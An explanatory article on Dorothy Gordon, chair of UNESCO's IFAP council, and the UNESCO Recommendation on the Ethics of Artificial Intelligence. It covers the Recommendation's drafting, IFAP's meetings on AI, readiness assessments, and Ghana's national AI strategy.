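# Dorothy Gordon on the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

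## The Recommendation and Gordon's position at UNESCO

Dorothy Gordon is a Ghanaian specialist in technology and development. She chaired the intergovernmental council of the Information for All Programme (IFAP), a programme on access to information run by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. She held the post while UNESCO wrote and adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. IFAP works on related questions, but a different part of UNESCO produced the text. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021 as a shared set of values, principles and policies for governing AI. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, called it "the first global normative framework" on the subject, as Computer Weekly reported in *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

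### What a UNESCO recommendation requires

UNESCO's General Conference, in which each member state has one vote, can adopt conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority and no ratification. Under the rules in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), the Conference uses a recommendation to set out principles and norms on an issue, and invites member states to apply them through legislation or other steps that fit their constitutional practice.

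Under Article IV of UNESCO's Constitution, each state must put a new recommendation before its competent national authorities within a year of the session's close, which for this Recommendation meant by late November 2022. States must also report to the General Conference on their actions. The 1996 rules set the deadline for first reports at two months before the next ordinary session, but contain no penalty for a state that sends nothing. The Conference then comments in a general report sent to governments and the United Nations. Azoulay said after the adoption that UNESCO would ask its members to report regularly on their progress.

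A government must consider the Recommendation and report on its response, but it does not have to follow it. In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, the General Conference recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". Paragraph 4 addresses governments as both regulators and users of AI, and also offers guidance to companies and other bodies.

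### How the text is built

UNESCO chose not to give AI a single definition because any definition would have to change with the technology (paragraph 2). Most of the Recommendation's 141 numbered paragraphs fall into three layers: values, which are ideals; principles, which spell out those values; and policy areas, which contain the measures that governments should take.

| Layer | Paragraphs | Contents |
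|---|---|---|
| Four values | 13–24 | Human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Ten principles | 25–47 | Proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; adaptive governance with many stakeholders |
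| Eleven policy areas | 50–130 | Ethical impact assessment; governance and stewardship; data; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

A few provisions are fairly strict. Nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance (paragraph 26), humans should as a rule not cede life-and-death decisions to them (36), and states should not give them legal personality (68). Much of the rest leaves room for judgement. When values or principles conflict, paragraph 11 calls for an assessment of the particular case, and any limit on human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate.

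The Recommendation's commitment to inclusion bears directly on countries with little AI industry of their own. Inclusion first appears as a value, in paragraphs 19 to 21. People should be able to take part whatever their origin, sex, language or disability, and others should help poorer countries overcome their lack of infrastructure, skills and law, and never exploit it. Paragraphs 28 to 30 turn this value into a principle of fairness. Governments should promote access to AI systems with locally relevant content and narrow the gap between town and countryside. People who suffer discrimination from an algorithm should have an effective remedy. The most technologically advanced countries have "a responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced.

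Under the Recommendation's policy areas, governments should develop the digital infrastructure needed for inclusive AI (paragraph 59) and make development teams and training data reflect their populations (67). They should bring girls and women, minorities and people with disabilities into AI education, including as leaders (105). They should also set up mechanisms to bring poorer countries into international discussions of AI governance, for instance by paying for participation, and make it easier for those countries' delegates to travel (60).

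The tasks become more specific from layer to layer, but the funding commitments do not. Paragraph 28 refers to solidarity, and paragraph 60 turns this into a mechanism that might include funds, without specifying a sum, donor or deadline. This is a serious gap for a state that lacks the capacity (the skills, institutions, money and infrastructure) to judge, buy, build and regulate AI.

UNESCO promised two practical tools. One, the ethical impact assessment, is a procedure for identifying the likely benefits and harms of a particular AI system before anyone releases or buys it. Under paragraphs 50 to 53, assessors should examine effects on labour, the environment and human rights, especially the rights of vulnerable people. They should also plan how to prevent, reduce and monitor the risks. Developers should test any system that may threaten human rights before it reaches the market. Governments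 should set a procedure for their own authorities, with outside review and, where appropriate, publication. Under paragraph 57, public bodies should first ask whether AI is an appropriate choice at all.

The readiness assessment covers a whole country. In paragraph 49, UNESCO accepts that states start from different positions in law, science, education, infrastructure and many other areas, and undertakes to develop a method to help "interested Member States" find out how ready they are.

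### From mandate to adoption

In November 2019 the General Conference asked the Director-General to prepare a recommendation for its next session, two years later. COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, had produced a preliminary study that year. In March 2020 Azoulay appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group to write the draft. Media Rights Agenda described its 24 members as leading experts on the social, economic and cultural challenges of AI. The pandemic forced them to work online, and they had a first version in about six weeks.

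UNESCO consulted on that version from June to August 2020. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the online consultation drew more than 800 responses, over 500 people joined regional meetings, and about 500 attended workshops run by partner organisations. Together these produced more than 50,000 comments. That is nearly 30 for each response or participant, so the well-known total is better evidence that people read the draft closely than that a very large number of people took part.

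The experts revised their text by early September, and UNESCO sent it to governments. Forty-eight member states replied with comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the draft in January and February 2021. UNESCO sent out the new draft in March, according to its *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021). The schedule followed UNESCO's rules, which require governments to receive a first report fourteen months before the Conference opens and a final report seven months before.

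Governments then negotiated the wording online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records around 300 participants from 102 member states, plus observers. Delegates got through only a small part of the text in April, so they held twelve days of extra consultations before the June session, working through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

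Russia proposed the phrase "on a voluntary basis" during these talks to underline that the text would not bind anyone. The other delegations accepted it, although several thought the point was already obvious. Russia also objected to the passages on the two assessments and on monitoring, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other delegations disagreed and pointed out that the word "interested" already limited readiness assessments to states that wanted one.

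The adopted text is also softer than the September 2020 draft in other places. The experts had wanted UNESCO to publish a comparative index of national AI ethics policies, which the adopted text omits. They had also asked governments to "regulate and intervene" against monopolies and warned that large technology companies could exploit poorer countries. Under the adopted paragraph 120, states should take "appropriate steps" to keep markets competitive. The paragraph still refers to the greater exposure of poorer countries, but no longer mentions large technology companies.

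Iran and Russia tried to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights over local custom (paragraph 65), but failed. Delegates also kept the protection of whistle-blowers despite reservations from the same two states. When the United Kingdom asked about the source of paragraph 23, on the bonds between human beings, the answer was Ubuntu, the African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people.

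Access to information, IFAP's subject, had a mixed outcome. Some governments wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Negotiators agreed to remove the language of rights from passages on access to information but to keep privacy as a right. However, while the September 2020 draft had ten policy areas and put its paragraph on the media at the end of the one on health, the adopted text has eleven, including one on communication and information.

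The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. UNESCO later wrote that all 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, which means without a counted vote.

### Gordon's career and the IFAP chair

Before joining IFAP, Gordon worked in development and technology training. SDG Academy's *Institution* page for IFAP describes Gordon as a development economist who held senior posts at the United Nations Development Programme in India, Geneva, New York and Zambia. According to ICEGOV's *Dorothy Gordon*, a profile for a conference series on digital government, Gordon then spent over a decade running a technology training centre in Ghana, the Ghana-India Kofi Annan Centre of Excellence in ICT, and was its first Director-General. World Science Forum's *Ms Dorothy Gordon* mentions efforts there to bring more women into science and engineering and to support Ghanaian start-ups.

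Several of Gordon's other appointments concern internet and AI governance. Creative Commons' *Dorothy Gordon* lists membership of the Global Commission on Internet Governance and of an expert working group of the intergovernmental Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. It also describes Gordon as an advocate of open-source technology and of UNESCO's ROAM principles, under which the internet should respect human rights, be open and accessible to all, and be governed by many kinds of participants. UNESCO took note of those principles, along with many other documents, in the Recommendation's preamble. WSA, which runs awards for digital projects with a social purpose, lists board seats at UNESCO's Institute for Information Technologies in Education, the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, the Linux Professional Institute and the digital identity company Yoti.

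The firmest date for Gordon's time as IFAP chair is 2 March 2020, when the council met in Paris and unanimously re-elected Gordon for 2020–2021, according to what appears to be UNESCO's own announcement in India Education Diary's *Pledging support to those most in need*. The re-election implies an earlier term, and the World Science Forum referred to Gordon as chair in 2019. SDG Academy dates the whole tenure from 2018 to 2023, but those start and end years come from a secondary biography and are less certain. By May 2026 the chair was Ambassador Salih Abdullah, as Digital Watch's *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* reported. The 2020–2021 term is the most relevant to the Recommendation because it runs from the month Azoulay appointed the experts to the adoption.

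### IFAP and the drafting of the Recommendation

UNESCO set up IFAP in 2001 as a forum for governments to discuss and cooperate on access to information and knowledge. Its council had 22 member states when Gordon was re-elected. She chaired the six-member bureau that led the council, which had one member from each of UNESCO's regional electoral groups. The International Publishers Association's *IPA Vice President at 13th UNESCO IFAP Council* lists the programme's six priorities as information for development, information literacy, preservation, ethics, accessibility and multilingualism in cyberspace.

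Within UNESCO, IFAP's links are with the Communication and Information Sector, whose head addressed the council in March 2020 and promised it staff support. The Recommendation came out of the Social and Human Sciences Sector. That sector's Assistant Director-General and bioethics section supported the expert group, and the sector's name is on the published text. Paragraph 138, on promoting the Recommendation, lists COMEST and UNESCO's two bioethics committees but not IFAP. The much longer list of partners in the 2020 draft also omitted IFAP. UNESCO's rules for making recommendations include no step for a programme like IFAP. The Director-General prepares a draft, governments comment and negotiate, and the General Conference adopts the recommendation.

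Gordon might still have been one of the 24 experts in the Ad Hoc Expert Group, but there is no evidence of it. Her profiles by SDG Academy, Creative Commons, ICEGOV and WSA list many boards and commissions, but not this group. Her membership is unlikely, though still possible, because it would be odd to leave out a seat on the body that drafted a global standard.

IFAP has one documented connection with the drafting, through its Information Ethics Working Group. The group, one of six in IFAP, brings together academics and officials from several regions under Yves Poullet, an emeritus professor at the University of Namur in Belgium. UNESCO's page *Information Ethics Working Group (IEWG)* states, in a passage written before the Recommendation was adopted, that the group "has brought its expertise" to it. The page does not specify which draft or paragraph the group contributed to, or whether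 it worked directly with the drafters, replied to the public consultation or contributed in some other way. The rapporteur's account of the 2021 negotiations does not mention IFAP. Gordon is not on the group's list of members, and chairing the parent programme is not evidence that Gordon took part in the group's contribution.

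## Gordon's statements on AI and IFAP's work on the Recommendation

Gordon's clearest known statement on AI dates from May 2019, six months before UNESCO's General Conference asked for a recommendation on the subject. Jean Lebel, president of the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, had invited Gordon to Montréal to speak about AI and international development. According to AI4D's short summary of the talk, *UNESCO’s Dorothy Gordon*, Gordon spoke about the opportunities AI offered the Global South and argued that countries would have to keep working together for AI to be used responsibly and for people's benefit.

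Gordon added a warning based on many developing countries' experience of introducing earlier technologies. A major problem, Gordon said, was "decision-makers with no ability to judge whether the technology they're being sold" would deliver. The remark was about new technologies in general and came before anyone had begun drafting the Recommendation, but it is relevant because UNESCO left governments nearly all the work of applying the Recommendation.

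### The argument about decision-makers

AI4D quotes only one sentence of the warning, so what follows is a reconstruction of the reasoning behind it. Governments mostly buy their AI. A seller knows more than the buyer about how well a product works, and may profit from the sale even if it works badly. When the official who decides cannot judge the product and has no adviser who can, the government must take the seller's word and cannot reliably reject a system that will fail.

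African governments will probably be buyers of AI. When UNESCO launched a survey of their AI needs, it said that companies, universities and governments outside the continent were developing these technologies for themselves, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO launches Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa*.

It is harder to establish whether officials lack the ability to judge. Sibal and Neupane (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa*, reported that the governments that replied wanted help with standards, policy advice, training, building networks and gender equality. That fits Gordon's warning, though a request for help does not measure skill. Asking for help also counts slightly against the warning, since a minister who knows the limits of their own judgement can seek advice before signing a contract.

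Gordon was talking about whether a product works, while the Recommendation is mostly about whether a government ought to use it. In practice it is hard to answer one question without the other. Suppose a ministry buys a system to detect fraud among 100,000 welfare claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system is 95% accurate, as the seller promised, which means it flags 95% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 950 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about five in six of the people under suspicion have done nothing wrong. An official who is satisfied with the 95% figure and does not ask how rare fraud is will miss this.

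Under the Recommendation, the ministry should first have asked whether AI was an appropriate choice. To answer that, it needed someone who could do that calculation and find out whether the seller had tested the system on people like those who would be making claims. The ethical impact assessment depends on the same skills. If a ministry has to copy its answers from the seller's brochure, the assessment gives it no added protection. If Gordon was right, a state with nobody to check what a seller says can adopt all ten of the Recommendation's principles and still buy the wrong system.

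Ministers can rely on specialists to judge technology for them, as they rely on regulators and inspectors when they approve vaccines and bridges. A government could hire independent testers, run a trial before committing itself, or pay only when a system meets agreed targets. But it would still need specialists to design the trial and choose the targets, and some governments have too few. Sharing specialists with other governments would help. UNESCO's survey pointed to the value of coordination among African countries with similar problems, and Gordon's call for international cooperation in the same talk fits with that idea.

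Governments in rich countries can also lack expertise in AI. In 2023 Gabriela Ramos, then the UNESCO Assistant Director-General responsible for the Recommendation, described a project with the Dutch authority for digital infrastructure, backed by the European Commission. It aimed to make Dutch and other European authorities better at supervising AI before the European Union's AI Act took effect. Rich and developing countries differ in how much expertise their governments start with and whether they can pay for more.

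Officials also make bad purchases for reasons other than ignorance. They may understand a product and still buy it because a donor is paying, the launch will look good, or they have been bribed. Training does not address these causes, but open tenders and published audits might. Even officials with excellent judgement need legal powers and working infrastructure. At the launch of UNESCO's survey, Namibia's ambassador, Albertus Aochamub, said that a 2007 telecommunications act was the only policy governing AI in the country. Only 51% of Namibians had access to the internet.

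Governments can take steps to ease the shortage Gordon described. In July 2025 Ghana's government and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) opened a three-day residential course on AI for ministers and senior officials. UNDP (2025) announced that the course would cover the basics of AI, its ethical and policy implications, and its uses in public services. A three-day course might teach ministers what to ask AI sellers, but it is too short to teach them how to check the answers, so they will still need specialists.

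Gordon's warning is also dated in one respect. She pictured AI being sold to an official who could in principle refuse it. Since late 2022, a great deal of AI has reached people without going through any such official. Civil servants, teachers and students can open a chatbot in a browser without a ministry's approval, and better purchasing would not affect that use.

### Gordon on rights, inclusion and capacity

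Gordon has made no known public statement about the Recommendation itself, whether on its text, the negotiations or readiness assessments. Her known public statements concern AI or digital technology more broadly, and most are about capacity.

Gordon has made no known first-hand statement on human rights and AI. Gordon's support for the ROAM principles is good evidence of a general commitment to human rights, but those principles are about the internet, and Gordon's biographers do not explain how Gordon would apply them to, say, facial recognition or automated welfare decisions.

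Slightly more material is available on inclusion, though none of it is about AI. In *Stability and Innovation*, Gordon (2025) wrote about Ghana's digital economy for a global review by WSA, the awards body on whose board Gordon sits. The chapter's subtitle is about women entrepreneurs and mobile money, and its summary describes a country where people produce plenty of digital content but still rely on content from abroad. Similar concerns arise in debates about language and AI, since a model trained mostly on foreign text will have little information about local life, but the summary does not make that connection. Creative Commons describes Gordon as a Pan-Africanist and feminist who works for more policy action on technology's effects on society. Gordon has no known statement on gender bias in AI systems or on AI in African languages.

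Gordon speaks most fully about capacity. Six years after Montréal, the summary of the Ghana chapter lists infrastructure setbacks and skills shortages among the country's problems. It credits most of the success to the private sector, despite the government's involvement, and names the start-ups Nandimobile and SnooCode. One could infer from this and the 2019 warning that local companies may already have some of the expertise a ministry lacks, although such a company may itself be hoping to sell to the ministry.

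Open-source software is another partial solution to the problem of the uninformed buyer. ICEGOV describes Gordon as a strong advocate of local innovation built on open source, whose code anyone may inspect and change. A government that uses such software can change supplier without starting again. It can also examine how a system works, but only if it has engineers of its own or can ask a university's. There is also less to inspect in AI than in ordinary software, because much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data, and a developer may publish the model without the data.

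AI4D also links to an interview that Gordon gave in French to Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster. Its title is a question about whether AI could serve development in Africa, but the summary includes none of its content. The interview may well contain more of Gordon's views on AI than any other source. However, it likely dates from the same visit to Montréal, and if so, it probably adds nothing about the Recommendation.

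### IFAP's meetings on AI

Gordon made few statements on AI, but two of IFAP's working groups held regular meetings on the subject. The Working Group on Information Accessibility, led by Cordel Green, head of Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission, ran a yearly online conference called Artificial Intelligence for Information Accessibility. The second conference took place on 28 September 2021, two months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. According to UNESCO IFAP, presenters discussed whether algorithms could be creative and how people might use AI to express themselves.

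The 2022 conference came closer to the Recommendation's concerns. Forty experts discussed the benefits and risks of AI and of putting government services online. The Guardian Nigeria's *Promoting AI for e-Governance, access to information* included a call for ethical AI that would protect free expression and free choice and give everyone access to information. The organisers let people watch talks on demand, and UNESCO IFAP reported that Green explained at the fourth conference, in 2023, that this widened the audience. AI ethics came up at these conferences, but their main purpose was to discuss access to information, not to apply the Recommendation.

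The meetings linked to Yves Poullet's Information Ethics Working Group focused mainly on the Recommendation. IFAP held an online session with 125 experts and stakeholders on 20 April 2022, five months after the Recommendation's adoption, and a workshop followed in Hyderabad, India, in September. In October 2023 the group continued the discussion in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy.

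### The 2023 workshop on generative AI

The Kyoto workshop, a 90-minute round table on 12 October, was about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. ChatGPT had appeared a year after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, so the organisers wanted to know whether the Recommendation's principles were adequate for a technology its drafters had not seen. They also asked whether a moratorium was needed. Earlier that year, an open letter had called for a six-month halt to developing the most powerful systems.

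The programme listed Gordon as a civil society speaker for the African group, but neither the official report, IGF's *WS #313 Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023), nor the transcript records any contribution from Gordon. In the closing round, Poullet asked five panellists in turn for a recommendation, but not Gordon. Gordon most likely did not take part, and either way, none of the workshop's proposals can be credited to Gordon.

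Ramos opened by video and described UNESCO's two tools. UNESCO was testing the ethical impact assessment and working with 50 governments on readiness assessments. Ramos also gave examples of the harms AI can cause. ChatGPT had produced stories in which female characters had less power and were defined by their looks and family roles. A researcher had found that an image generator, asked for Black doctors treating white children, kept producing white doctors and Black children.

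Nobody on the panel wanted a moratorium. Changfeng Chen, a Chinese media scholar, called it a drastic measure that was unlikely to work for long. She preferred cautious regulation like the rules China had introduced that July, which require companies offering generative AI to use lawful sources of data, respect intellectual property and manage risks. Stefaan Verhulst, of New York University's Governance Laboratory, thought a ban would mostly protect the companies already in the lead. Omor Faruque, a 17-year-old in the online audience who had founded a children's organisation in Bangladesh, suggested considering a moratorium until safeguards for young people were in place. He also suggested a public register of the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products.

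Verhulst also argued for openness, which bears on Gordon's 2019 warning. He said outsiders can look for weaknesses in published models, but with closed models they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Verhulst accepted that people could misuse open models but thought the concentration of power in closed ones was just as serious. An audience member from Finland argued that this openness would also limit regulation, because people could already run language models on their own laptops and would soon be able to build them without much expertise. A government might then regulate commercial and official uses of AI, but not everyone who developed it.

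Poullet noticed that the speakers on China and the United States had described much the same ethical values, and concluded that the values were settled and the difficulty was enforcing them. The official report went further, describing a consensus on universal values, as expressed in the Recommendation. But two academics describing their countries' policies on a friendly panel are weak evidence of agreement between governments, which had disagreed about human rights and local custom when they negotiated the text in 2021. Poullet's point about enforcement is better supported, since several of the workshop's proposals, such as compulsory monitoring of AI systems inside companies and by society at large, would need national laws.

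The sharpest exchange was about inclusion. Siva Prasad Rambhatla argued that companies neglect people who bring them no profit, and that AI should instead be designed around local and regional needs, using local knowledge. Poullet replied that large language models have more than a billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and need enormous amounts of data, and asked how a small community could supply that much. Rambhatla answered that people should start by documenting local knowledge, so that there would be something to build with. That would help with missing content, but it does not fully answer Poullet's question, because a community could spend years recording its language and still have far too little text to train a large model by itself. It would probably have to add its material to another developer's model, and would continue to depend on that developer.

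Fabio Senne, who works on internet statistics in Brazil, showed that even people with access to technology can struggle to judge it. In a Brazilian survey of students aged 11 to 17, 43% agreed that the first result of an online search is the best one, and 40% did not know how to check information online. Gordon had worried about ministers who could not assess what companies were selling them, and Senne's figures suggest a similar weakness among the people who will use the products. One of the workshop's conclusions, that users should be more accountable for how they use generative AI, therefore looks premature, because it is hard to hold people responsible for avoiding errors that nobody has taught them to spot.

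Senne added that Brazil has more than 200 indigenous languages as well as Portuguese, and that early adopters of a technology tend to gain the most from it. Both points matter for the Recommendation's principle of fairness. A government that moves quickly may give the early benefits to people who are already well off, but it may lose those benefits if it waits until everyone is connected.

Dawit Bekele, a speaker from Africa's technical community, came closest to Gordon's argument. Bekele said that societies should choose for themselves how to use generative AI, but that some countries lacked the money and knowledge to do so. Bekele wanted UNESCO to ensure that people everywhere understood the issues and could deal with them locally, and wanted the big companies to support poor countries, including financially, so that those countries could decide what to take from the technology.

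These ideas went into the workshop's main appeal. According to IGF, the world now needed "local, inclusive and accountable implementation" of the agreed values, with money from international organisations and big technology companies. The emphasis on "local" came mostly from Rambhatla and from Verhulst, who had described how American states and cities were passing their own rules on AI. Rambhatla wanted national and international authorities to pay, and Bekele suggested asking companies for money.

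IFAP's part in this would be modest. Marielza Oliveira, the UNESCO official who ran the programme's staff work, told the workshop that IFAP promotes the Recommendation's implementation by supporting research, regional cooperation and the exchange of good practice. IFAP's strategic plan for 2023 to 2029 focuses particularly on how new technologies, including AI, affect access to information. Oliveira did not offer money for national programmes. Neither the workshop's appeal nor the Recommendation's paragraph on funding specified an amount or named a donor.

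Asking technology companies to pay also raises the problem Gordon described in Montréal. A state needs expertise so that it does not have to rely on the seller's word. If the seller pays for the training, chooses the trainers or supplies the test data, the state may learn to use that company's products very well and still be unable to tell when it should refuse them. Company money could help if it went into a common fund, outside the donors' control, that governments could use to hire their own testers and teachers. The workshop did not discuss how to arrange this.

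## Readiness assessments and national AI policy in Africa

Before a government hires testers or teachers, it must find out what expertise, laws and infrastructure it already has. UNESCO designed the readiness assessment, promised in paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, to help governments do this.

### Why one target does not suit every country

Golestan (Sally) Radwan, one of the 24 experts who wrote the first draft, also advised Egypt's government on AI. At a November 2020 session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020), Radwan explained why the drafters wanted a readiness assessment. Radwan said the wording of a global text has to be acceptable to every government but specific enough to put into practice, and negotiators tend to make it too vague to use.

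Radwan imagined a rule that every country should teach 1% of its people about AI. Finland, with 5.5 million people, would have to train about 50,000, and nearly all Finns had finished secondary school. Egypt, with 100 million people, would have to train about 1 million. Only 70% of Egyptians could read, according to the official figures Radwan cited, so many trainees would need to learn reading and writing first, then digital skills, and only then AI. Egypt's education budget was limited, and Radwan asked whether a government in that position should take money from basic schooling to pay for AI courses.

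Egypt could meet the target by choosing its million people from the 70 million or so who can already read, but this would leave out the people with the least education, whom the Recommendation's commitment to inclusion is supposed to help. To address this, Radwan proposed assessing each country separately and using the results to decide where UNESCO or other governments could help. Member states accepted the idea.

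### How an assessment works

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) includes a model plan that its field offices can adapt to each country and budget. UNESCO selects countries after consulting those offices or receiving requests from governments. It then seeks support from senior politicians so that ministries will cooperate. It also forms a national team of officials, academics, civil society groups, companies and its own staff. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's support. At a launch event, politicians declare their backing, UNESCO trains the team, and everyone agrees on a timetable.

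The team then works through more than a hundred questions in five areas, which UNESCO calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of what the team examines |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | National AI strategy, data protection, rules for buying AI, remedies for harm |
| Social and cultural | Gaps in internet use by sex and region, training data in local languages, public trust |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending, AI degrees, ethics courses, computers in schools |
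| Economic | AI jobs and skills, companies' spending on AI, plans for workers affected by automation |
| Technical and infrastructural | Electricity, internet access, data centres, official statistics |

UNESCO can fill in some answers beforehand with figures from public databases. Others describe laws and policies, and for most of these the team must also find out whether anyone has checked that they work. If the country has an AI strategy, the team looks for a budget, a detailed plan, a body in charge and arrangements for monitoring.

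A few of the measures are a poor fit for countries with little AI industry. One is the number of "grandmasters" per head on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. That number need not reflect how well a country regulates AI.

Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop to discuss missing information. Towards the end it presents a draft report to a wider group, a step Ghana's government calls validation. Participants comment on the draft but do not collect the evidence again. UNESCO then publishes the report, without ranking the country against others. The report comes with a roadmap, drawn up with the government, of the institutions and reforms the country needs.

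The government does not have to follow the roadmap. UNESCO sets no deadline for acting on it, and a reassessment takes place only if the government asks for one.

### What African governments reported and what the assessments found

UNESCO had asked African governments about their needs before it adopted the Recommendation. Sibal and Neupane received replies to their questionnaire from 32 countries. When several bodies in one country replied, Sibal and Neupane generally used the figures from the information technology department. Gordon is among the 21 people they thank for feedback on the survey and the report, though the acknowledgements do not describe anyone's suggestions.

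| What governments reported | Countries out of 32 |
|---|---|
| AI is a priority in the national development plan | 21 |
| A legal framework protects personal data | 22 |
| Some measures exist against algorithmic bias | 9 |
| Staff shortages make it hard to address AI ethics | 26 |
| Government staff have had help to learn about AI | 5 |
| Judges have had such help | 2 |
| Legislators have had such help | 1 |
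| The government wants UNESCO to support training for officials | 25 |

About two-thirds of these governments had made AI a priority, but fewer than one in six had started teaching their own staff about it. This is the best available evidence that Gordon's concern about decision-makers applied widely in Africa, though it relies on what governments reported about themselves. The survey may understate the problem, since governments with the fewest AI specialists were probably the least likely to respond.

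Readiness assessments go further because an outside researcher examines the evidence. In a submission to a United Nations panel on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) said over 70 countries were using the method but gave no separate total for Africa. Japan has paid for assessments in 24 countries, under projects for Africa and small island states. The European Commission is supporting another project in 18 countries worldwide.

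The same submission lists weaknesses that the assessments found. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44% in towns, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a global average of about 44%. In Senegal, AI tools for farming trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. Women made up fewer than 30% of the country's science and engineering students.

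Many of these figures come from public statistics that a ministry could look up itself. The assessments probably add more when they examine how institutions work. Chile's assessment, for instance, found that poor coordination on data between ministries made it hard for agencies to share information safely.

### Ghana's two launches

Ghana launched its assessment twice, first in 2024 at an event in Accra led by Ursula Owusu-Ekuful, then communications minister, and the country's Data Protection Commission. According to TechAfrica News' *Ghana Launches AI Readiness Assessment for Ethical AI Use with UNESCO Collaboration*, UNESCO's representative said Ghana was one of two African countries selected, and a colleague explained the method. Speakers also discussed internet access, training and an AI strategy already in preparation.

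The second launch took place on 27 November 2025, under a new government and a new minister, Samuel Nartey George. Acquah reported in *Ghana, UNESCO launch ethical AI readiness assessment* that George still spoke of the assessment as being in the future and said the ministry would set up a steering committee to oversee it. The 2024 event therefore most likely just announced and introduced the assessment, with the main work beginning around the second launch. Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations said the European Commission had sponsored the 2025 event through UNESCO.

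On 5 March 2026, Jerry John Kponyo, a professor at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, presented the assessment report to government officials, the ministry (2026) reported. Six days later, he presented the draft's main findings to academics. Ghana had made progress in adopting digital technology but had no binding rules specific to AI and no comprehensive framework for governing data, according to the ministry's account of that meeting (2026).

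A national validation session followed on 31 March, four months after the second launch. Ntow (2026), in *Ghana to leverage AI to deliver quality public service*, reported that George credited the assessment with giving Ghana a roadmap for adopting AI responsibly. Arnold Kavaarpuo, head of the Data Protection Commission, called for training across institutions so they could comply with data protection law.

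President John Mahama launched the national AI strategy on 24 April 2026, as NewsGhana reported in *Ghana's AI Strategy Needs Clean Business Data First*. The ministry had said that the assessment would inform the strategy, but the dates make it unlikely that it shaped the priorities in the published text. The ministry's *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) is dated December 2025, three months before the consultations for the assessment. The workshops for the strategy took place between March and October 2022, before UNESCO had released the assessment method. The strategy describes the assessment as work in progress and leaves it to a proposed Responsible AI Authority to act on the results. The findings can still affect how Ghana carries out the strategy.

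The strategy's acknowledgements thank more than 40 experts and several organisations, including the Ghana-India Kofi Annan Centre that Gordon once ran, but name no individuals. Gordon could have been one of the experts, though there is no evidence of it.

### Ghana's commitments and the assessment's findings

The strategy partly addresses the draft assessment's concern about data. The government would turn the Data Protection Commission into a stronger authority with offices in all 16 regions, write rules for classifying and sharing data, and require data protection clauses in public contracts for AI.

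The strategy is weaker on binding rules. The ministry proposes compulsory transparency reports for every AI system in the public sector, but generally prefers soft guidelines to avoid stifling innovation. NewsGhana's *AmCham Presses For Clearer AI Rules, Minister Wants Results* reported that Ghana's main American business group had asked for clearer rules. The request suggests that a lack of rules causes problems for companies too, though they may want clear rules without wanting strict ones.

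The strategy covers inclusion in some detail. Average 4G coverage is 41% in rural areas and 88% in towns, so the strategy includes rural networks and innovation hubs outside Accra. It also includes AI training for people with disabilities and informal workers, datasets in Ghanaian languages, and a target for women to fill 40% of places on AI fellowships and technical courses. The entry on preventing AI-related exploitation and ensuring gender equity falls well short of a plan, because the ministry only repeated the goal in the spaces for activities and responsible bodies.

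The main skills target is to train more than a million young people by 2033. That is about 3% of Ghana's population, three times the proportion in Radwan's example. The ministry also wants 10,000 experienced AI researchers by the same year, and training for teachers, judges and civil servants.

The ministry plans a National AI Fund of 5 billion cedis for 2025 to 2030 and 15 billion for the following five years. Elsewhere in the strategy, the fund's starting capital is $500 million, which equals 5 billion cedis only at an exchange rate of ten cedis to the dollar. The tables of planned actions list outcomes, activities, responsible bodies and years, but no costs. UNESCO's assessors are supposed to check whether a strategy allocates money to its measures, and Ghana's does poorly on that test.

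Several steps have followed the launch, mostly in education. In August 2026 Ghana added AI and coding to the curriculum from kindergarten to junior high school, according to allAfrica's *Ghana Bets On AI and Coding to Modernise Basic Education* (2026). The same month, the Ghana Education Trust Fund and UNESCO agreed to train teachers at technical and vocational institutions to use AI, as Ghanaian Times reported in *GETFund, UNESCO sign MoU AI programme* (2026). Both steps fit the strategy, but the new curriculum needs trained teachers and working computers, and the signed agreement does not show that anyone has been trained yet. Neither step creates the Responsible AI Authority, which the strategy calls for within its first year.

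### Does the method test officials' ability to buy AI?

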